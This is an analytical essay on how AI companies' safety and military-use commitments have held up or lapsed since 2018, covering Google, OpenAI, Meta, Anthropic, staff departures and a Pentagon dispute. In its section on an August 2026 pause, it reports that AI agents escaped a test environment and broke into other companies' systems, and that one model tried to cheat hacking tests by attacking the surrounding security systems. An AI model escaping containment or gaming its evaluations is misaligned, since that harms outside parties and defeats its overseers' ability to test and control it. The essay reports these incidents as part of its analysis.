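Since 2018, several AI companies, including Anthropic, have changed or dropped commitments. These commitments took different forms, so we can compare how stated missions and formal procedures have fared. Comparing old and new texts is much easier than finding out what the companies did, and the two kinds of evidence don't always match.

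### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles.

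Most of the Principles were broad aims, such as benefiting society and avoiding unfair bias. But Pichai also listed four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

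The Principles did not include a review procedure, but Google soon set one up. By the end of 2018 it had reviewed more than 100 projects against them. It had also decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions, so the pledge affected at least some of what Google sold.

The pledge also left room for a lot of military business. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google maintained that the Israeli contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Because injuring people is not the main purpose of a cloud service, Google could sell one to an army without breaking the letter of its pledge. Some employees thought this broke its spirit, and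 in 2024 Google dismissed dozens of them after protests at its offices.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new Principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any particular product. Google's managers could make this change alone because no law, trust or outside body restricted it.

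### Bans on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, the rules its customers must follow, banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. OpenAI then published a shorter version that no longer mentioned the military but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or injure people. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as helping a Pentagon research agency make widely used software more secure, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

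Meta kept its written ban on military use but made exceptions to it. The terms for its downloadable Llama models had prohibited military uses since 2023. In November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, but it left the prohibition in place for everyone else. Someone who read only the published terms would have thought Meta still refused all military work.

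Anthropic started making exceptions too. From June 2024 it let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance, and later got into a dispute with the Pentagon because it insisted on some of its remaining limits.

These bans were much more specific than a mission to benefit humanity, but they were no harder to change. None had an officer assigned to defend it, or required a review or waiting period before it could be amended. Their precision mainly helped outsiders see exactly what OpenAI had deleted.

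### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

Each year, American nonprofits have to file a public tax return that includes a description of their mission. OpenAI's nonprofit has changed its description several times.

In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI removed the promise of openness in its return for 2018. The returns for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", again unconstrained by a need for profit. In the return for 2024, filed in November 2025, OpenAI removed both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general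 intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The loss of "safely", the change critics noticed most, is weak evidence that OpenAI had come to care less about safety. The new wording is almost the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also lacked the word, so the company may just have made its documents match. In the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI gave the mission in this shorter form and in the next sentence committed itself to "safely developing and deploying" its systems. OpenAI also accepted legally binding safety conditions from two state attorneys general the month before it filed the return.

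The deletion of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because it brought the text into line with a change OpenAI had already made. OpenAI had removed the cap on its investors' returns in October 2025, and after that a claim that it didn't need to make money would have been hard to defend.

### Offices that outlast the limits they enforce

Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) far more heavily than OpenAI has rewritten its mission. Every version has still included a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report breaches. But Anthropic also widened the policy's competitor clause and then gave up its firm promise to pause.

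OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar way. The original version, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", graded models from low to critical. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lowest grades, which it said had played no part in its work in practice. It also rewrote the rule for the top grade, saying it would "halt further development" of a model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

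The same revision changed what the framework covers. OpenAI began to track AI that can speed up AI research as a separate danger. It stopped tracking persuasion, because it thought other policies dealt with that better, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of dangers that need more study. It also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

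The Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that recommends safeguards, kept its role throughout. The procedural parts of both frameworks have lasted, but this is weak evidence for the value of formal procedures, because an office doesn't stop the company from doing anything and so is easier to keep than a limit. Anthropic's officer could approve releases in 2023 and still can, under a rule that now allows more of them. The officer also helps draft amendments to the policy and would be unlikely to propose abolishing the post. The reporting channel also remains in the text, but that doesn't show whether staff use it or what happens when they do.

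### What sixteen companies could show

The largest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers eight voluntary commitments that seven companies jointly made to the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies signed over the following year. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses, and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government has since rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments, so their text remains intact.

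In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

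OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. On average, the companies could document only a little over half of what they had promised. The published paper gives the average as 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the abstract on the journal's website gives 52%.

The companies that signed first scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed two months later. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, had the six highest scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first signatories' businesses better. Some of the commitments made little sense for the later signatories, since a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

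Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights. The average was 17% according to the abstract, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and if the other two that scored above zero met one each, the average would be 16.7%. Only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats.

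A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Apple or Nvidia, for example, might protect its model weights very well and still score zero.

A point is also weak evidence that a company kept a commitment. Companies scored an average of 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and received points anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company did other things that worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

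We also can't tell from the scores whether signing changed any company's behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies have always liked to advertise that. Only two documented sharing non-public information with the government, and none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI. Half scored zero on rewards for reporting weaknesses, which should have been easy to document because they work only if people know about them. The scores leave out promises that were not on the White House's list, such as OpenAI's pledge that same month to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superintelligent AI.

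The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to report what they have done, for instance after six months. The White House had asked for neither, which largely explains why the study could establish so little about what companies did, even though it covered hundreds of documents.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A company can follow a testing procedure for years without giving up anything important. OpenAI had promised to stop development if a model reached a certain level, which would be a greater sacrifice, and in August 2026 a model came close to that level.

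On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

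OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.
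- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training.
- From 7 August, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Much of this was still on hold on 18 August.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. The run was already on hold when OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August, so the delay lasted at least ten days.

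During the pause, smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, as did work on OpenAI's products. Even so, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its AI development over safety concerns. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring alone would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

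#### Which clause applied

Three passages in the framework could have applied to Astra. The strictest commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Another requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while such a model is still in development. The third extends the need for additional safeguards to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level.

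The third passage best fits what OpenAI did on 7 August. The company had not yet declared Astra to be at the Critical level, and it stopped only work that failed its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. OpenAI did not cite its competitor clause, although it could have tried to argue that rivals were close behind.

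OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, four days after restarting the large training run. The promise to halt therefore never stopped all work on a model that OpenAI had declared Critical. On a generous reading, the company fulfilled the clause's purpose because it acted on a suspicion, wrote the missing security rules and resumed once they were in place. On a stricter reading, OpenAI had promised to halt until it had a Critical standard, and it has described its new safeguards without publishing a standard that outsiders could check them against.

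One expectation in the framework clearly went unmet. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still working on the update when Astra reached that level.

#### How much the break-in mattered

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research. Its explanations differ in emphasis. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the break-in to harden its systems.

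Most plausibly, the break-in caused the two-week pause and the threshold caused the restrictions on Astra. Both probably contributed to the delay to the largest run. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before it scaled up further, and the break-in had given it an obvious reason to worry. Only the restrictions on Astra are good evidence that the framework worked, and even these might have been looser if OpenAI's agents had not just attacked another company.

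The framework at least gave OpenAI's leaders a public reason for stopping. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we always said we would take action" if models' abilities got ahead of safety work. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, expects public commitments to work this way. In the same month, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its latest Risk Report were followed.

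#### How the pause ended

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release under the framework. The testing report it had promised for the launch, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated two days later. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

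These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one prohibited request in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on programs that monitor users and can interrupt the model. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The company designed the tests, decided what result was good enough and judged that Astra had passed, as its framework allows.

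OpenAI has not settled what to do with its promise to halt. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version is meant to connect the safeguards for training and release, and to suit more capable models. It does not appear to have come out yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models against the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, sets out the company's safeguards by stage: sealed-off test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. The rewritten framework could turn the August measures into firm rules. It could also replace the promise to halt with a description of what OpenAI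 already does, which would be much easier to keep.

### Eight commitments compared

| Commitment | Form and date | Who could change it | What happened to the text | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Pledge within a stated mission, 2018 | Google's managers | Removed in February 2025 | Some products held back; military cloud contracts while the pledge was in force |
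| OpenAI: no military use | Rule for customers, in force until January 2024 | OpenAI's managers | Removed, except for the ban on weapons and injury | Defence partnership and Pentagon contract within 18 months |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | Licence terms, 2023 | Meta's managers | Kept | American agencies and contractors exempt since November 2024 |
| OpenAI: AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Stated mission, tax return for 2022 | OpenAI's nonprofit | Shortened in the return for 2024 | Too vague to judge |
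| Anthropic: responsible officer and reporting channel | Formal procedure, 2023 | Anthropic's board | Kept in every version | Officer active; use of the channel hard to see from outside |
| Anthropic: firm promise to pause | Pause clause in a safety framework, 2023 | Anthropic's board | Replaced by narrower promises in February 2026 | Never triggered; voluntary delays in November 2026 |
| Sixteen companies: White House commitments | Joint pledge, 2023–24 | Any signatory could stop complying | Unchanged | Public evidence for a little over half |
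| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level | Pause clause in a safety framework, 2023, reworded 2025 | OpenAI | Under revision since August 2026 | Partial pause in August 2026 |

There is little evidence in these texts that formal procedures last longer than missions. Google's pledge, which specified no procedure, lasted six years and eight months. Anthropic's firm promise to pause, backed by an officer, a board and a detailed policy, lasted two years and five months. The abandoned commitments all ruled out something the company had come to want, such as a military customer or the freedom to keep up with a rival. The companies left three of the texts in place, but these did little to constrain them. Meta exempted American agencies from its ban, Anthropic's officer and reporting channel set no limit on its models, and the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their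 commitments.

Procedures fare better when judged by what the companies did. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each had a model that might have crossed a threshold, and each did expensive work on safeguards without first establishing that the model was dangerous. Both companies had a written trigger that specified when to act. A mission has no such trigger, so a company can't publicly show in this way that it kept its mission, even if the mission influences what employees do every day.

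Eight cases chosen because they are well documented cannot settle the question. Journalists report when a company drops a promise but rarely when it keeps one, so dropped promises are probably over-represented. OpenAI accounts for three of the eight cases and Anthropic for two, so one company's habits could explain several results. The effect of a commitment's form is also hard to separate from that of its subject, because most of the bans without procedures concerned military work, for which demand grew enormously, while the procedures concerned dangerous models. Google might still have removed its weapons pledge in 2025 even if it had appointed an officer to enforce it.

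The August pause is the best evidence for procedures, but people who favour legal control can also claim it as evidence for their view. By August 2026 California law required OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, and the document OpenAI had written to meet its legal duties applied parts of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have had good reason to advise against ignoring the Critical threshold.

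## What happens when leaders, teams or owners change

A company keeps a commitment partly because particular people argue for it, find money for it and know how to carry it out. When those people leave, the written commitment remains, but their successors may lack the interest, budget or knowledge to follow it. A new owner may have different goals. The best measurements of how much survives such changes come from Indian textile mills.

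### Indian mills nine years later

In 2008, economists began an experiment with large weaving firms near Mumbai. They picked 38 management practices that are routine in good factories, such as recording quality defects and servicing machines before they break down. Consultants spent a month assessing each of 14 randomly chosen plants, then four more months helping its managers adopt the practices. Six other plants got only the assessment and served as a comparison. In the first year, the full programme raised productivity by about 17%.

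For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received the full programme had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. When asked why a practice had lapsed, firms often cited a change of manager or the directors' lack of time. Plants were also more likely to drop a practice if few other firms used it.

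In these cases, a practice lapsed when a manager who understood the defect records left or a director stopped asking to see them, without anyone deciding to end it. A practice that is common elsewhere may survive better because the new manager has probably used it in an earlier job. If so, the more unusual an AI company's safeguard is, the more likely it is to be lost when its main supporter leaves.

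The experiment covered only 17 firms, but the plants that got help were chosen at random, so we can be fairly confident that the consulting caused the lasting difference. The evidence on why practices lapsed is weaker, since trouble at a mill could cause it both to lose its manager and to neglect its records. The practices also made money for the mills, while a promise to delay a profitable product costs money, so guessing that half of an AI company's commitments would survive is probably optimistic.

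### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the other three did not work there. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. As directors of the nonprofit that controlled the business, they were entitled to dismiss him.

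Over the following weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. The signatories alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. By 22 November Altman had agreed to return, and Sutskever and two of the outside directors had lost their board seats.

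The board had the same legal powers at the end of that week as at the beginning, but three of the four directors who had used them were no longer on the board, and any later director would know this. This matters to people who rely on legal control, because a right will probably be used less often when those who use it lose their positions.

The crisis also raises doubts about relying on employees to defend a company's mission. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board, which was responsible for the mission. Many probably believed that the mission needed a functioning company. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

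A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. By that account, the dismissal was not a failed attempt to enforce a safety promise.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

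"To date" meant July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI tripled its computing power in a year, the same amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't publish a timetable for providing the computing power, name anyone responsible for providing it, or say what the team could do if it received less than promised.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its members into other research groups. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's public complaint that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

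Later that month Fortune published a fuller account based on about half a dozen unnamed people. They said the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. OpenAI has not released figures showing how much the team received, but on the available evidence it did not keep the pledge. The pledge still had three years to run, so the company could in theory have caught up, but after May there was no Superalignment team to receive the computing power.

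The team was already short of computing power while the pledge's sponsors, Sutskever and Leike, still worked there, so their leaving doesn't fully explain why the pledge failed. Leike complained about the shortage, among other things. Sutskever's loss of his board seat in November may have made the team's position worse. Still, the shortage helped to drive people out, and their departure then removed any remaining chance of correcting it.

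OpenAI kept reorganising this kind of work. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned and the company closed his team. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after sixteen months, and gave the team's leader a new post, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Three closures in under two years make it hard for anyone to build up the knowledge that a long commitment needs, even though a team can close because it has finished its work or because another group can do it better.

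### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its status came into dispute in the summer of 2026.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

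OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree that different people now handle different dangers, but disagree about whether those people still make up a team. As Constantin points out, under the reported arrangement no single team considers all the dangers together. That could matter a great deal, because a model with only moderate ability in biology may be more dangerous if it is also excellent at hacking. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain considers them together, but outsiders can't tell whether she has the time and authority to act on what she finds.

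The merger with research could also either help or hurt safety work. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear about a dangerous model months earlier. But if their manager is judged mainly on research results, they may lose their independence, as financial aid officers did in the colleges Besharov and Khurana describe.

About a week after the team's reported breakup, OpenAI restricted work on Astra under the Preparedness Framework, so somebody still knew how to apply the procedure and had enough influence to do it. But a week is a short test. The staff who assessed Astra could still draw on habits formed under the old arrangement, whereas the Indian mills had nine years to lose theirs.

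### A new owner at Twitter

In April 2021 Twitter publicly promised to study whether its algorithms caused harm and to share what it found. Its team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, was responsible for the work.

By any of the usual tests, Twitter was keeping its promise. The team published results that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. One study found that Twitter's photo-cropping program slightly favoured white people over black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using it. Another found that in six of the seven countries examined, Twitter's algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones.

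Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Eight days later he dismissed about half of its staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team. That left hardly anyone to carry out the 2021 promise, so he did not need to amend it. Keeping the cropping program retired took no further work, but studying another algorithm would have required staff with the expertise to do it.

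The team's dismissal is weak evidence that Musk objected to its work in particular. He was cutting costs everywhere, at a company that he said was losing more than $4 million a day. He also wasn't opposed to all openness, since in March 2023 he published part of the code that recommends posts. A new owner who doesn't value a commitment can end it as completely as one who opposes it.

Twitter's promise had a capable team, a record of publication and the previous managers' support behind it, but nothing bound a buyer to keep it. Of these cases, this one most strongly supports legal control, although a trust or charter would have had to protect the team's budget as well as the promise.

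### New people or a new strategy?

When a commitment lapses after a change of leader, people blame the new leader, and some research seems to support that view. Davidson, Dey and Smith attributed about 60% of the variation in American companies' social responsibility scores to who was chief executive (*CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, 2019).

That figure probably overstates the effect of a new chief executive. Boards often replace a chief executive because they want a different strategy, and that strategy would have changed the scores whoever they appointed. Other events during an executive's tenure, such as a recession, can also look like the executive's influence.

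*Managers With and Without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) separates the effect of a new leader from the effect of a board's decision to change direction. It looks at companies whose chief executives had died, fallen ill or retired in the ordinary way, so the board had not timed the departure to change the company's direction. These companies' investment and borrowing policies changed no more than usual. They changed more after other departures. The study didn't cover safety or social responsibility, but it is a good reason to ask what a company had decided before its leader left.

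The order of events helps to distinguish departures that led to a change in an AI company's course from those that followed one. At Twitter the owner changed first and the team disappeared within days. At OpenAI the Superalignment team ran short of computing power before its leaders resigned. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 because it had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised to label them and not to let them influence answers, but Hitzig argued that advertising would create "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Keeping her would not have reversed the new strategy.

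Some of the best-known reversals happened without a change of leader. Sundar Pichai led Google when it made its weapons pledge and was still leading it when it dropped the pledge, and the same was true of Dario Amodei and Anthropic's promise to pause. A commitment that depends on the person who made it can therefore fail if that person leaves or if they stay and change their mind.

### The resignations of 2026

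Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his full statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

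This is a serious problem for the view that commitments last if staff believe in them. Coxon described Anthropic colleagues who believed in the purpose and had concluded that it required them to keep going. Two who stayed agreed publicly with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

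David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

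Robinson knew as well as anyone what the reports contained and how the company used them, so his judgment deserves weight. If he is right, OpenAI carried out a formal procedure twelve times without becoming careful enough. The procedure continued after he left, and OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-6.2 about six weeks after his resignation became public. It is much harder to determine whether the reports have become less frank since then.

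Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks survived a similar loss. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Mrinank Sharma, who headed the company's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February, writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving. The policy Anthropic published two weeks later kept the protections in place. By then many departments helped run them, so they no longer depended on one person's enthusiasm.

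Resignations attract more attention than appointments, so a company can seem to be losing conscientious staff faster than it is. Companies also hire such people. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a foundation, where he had led research on the risks of AI, to help design Claude's character.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

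In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published an open letter asking people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work there sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model and isn't slowing the race enough. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources. He has an interest in the matter, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer AI, and invited his readers to join such efforts.

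If commitments depend on the people who hold them, following Bengio's advice could destroy the commitments that remain. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a careless company where only ten employees worked seriously on the danger of misaligned AI, on a minimal budget. He thought they could still reduce the risk substantially and that "ten is much better than zero". In *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, a discussion below his post, a commenter objected that he greatly overestimated the influence and resources such staff would have. The Superalignment team's experience supports the objection. A co-founder of the company led the team, and it had been publicly promised computing power, but it still didn't get enough.

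Another comment in that discussion exempted Anthropic from the argument, because so many people there would already try to use reasonable safety techniques that one more would add little. This implies that a conscientious employee may do the most good at the company they have the most reason to leave.

In a post against what he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the writer Scott Alexander made a broader case for staying at AI companies. He supports a global pause but wants a backup plan in case it doesn't happen. Under that plan, the more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, then use the lead to make it safe. This depends on careful people working at those companies.

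Vitalik (2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*) replied that this is equivalent to openly seeking dominance, since both plans assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore go faster. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, made a similar criticism in an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. He argued that Anthropic's belief that only it would take proper precautions had sped up the race and made cooperation harder, according to Faisal (2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

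Supporters of quitting also think that it works, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, considers this obvious. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's statement and chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown within days. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had since signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Many people were ready to listen when Coxon resigned, and colleagues who had kept their jobs made his resignation more credible by agreeing with him.

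Employees have had the most effect on their own companies when large numbers acted together. Mass protest helped bring about Google's pledge on weapons, and the threat of mass resignation got Altman reinstated at OpenAI. A single resignation puts much less pressure on a chief executive, and it removes someone who might have joined a later protest.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described former colleagues who felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He doubted that the political will to restrain AI would appear while outsiders could not see what the companies were building. He therefore wants companies' safety frameworks to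 meet minimum standards and independent assessors to check that they do.

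## Whether outside pressure holds commitments in place or breaks them

Outside assessors of the kind Benton wants can publish what they find, but a company will act on the findings only if it has something to lose. AI companies need skilled staff, customers, governments' permission to operate, investors' money and a decent reputation. Anyone who can withhold one of these can press a company to keep a commitment or to drop it. The US Department of Defense tried to get Anthropic to drop one in 2026.

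### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

By early 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

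President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A supplier that refuses a customer's terms can expect to lose the contract, but this designation also affected Anthropic's business with other companies. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they could still use it for other work.

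Hegseth had relied on two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company challenged the two designations in different courts. The courts disagreed:

- On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation under one statute.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
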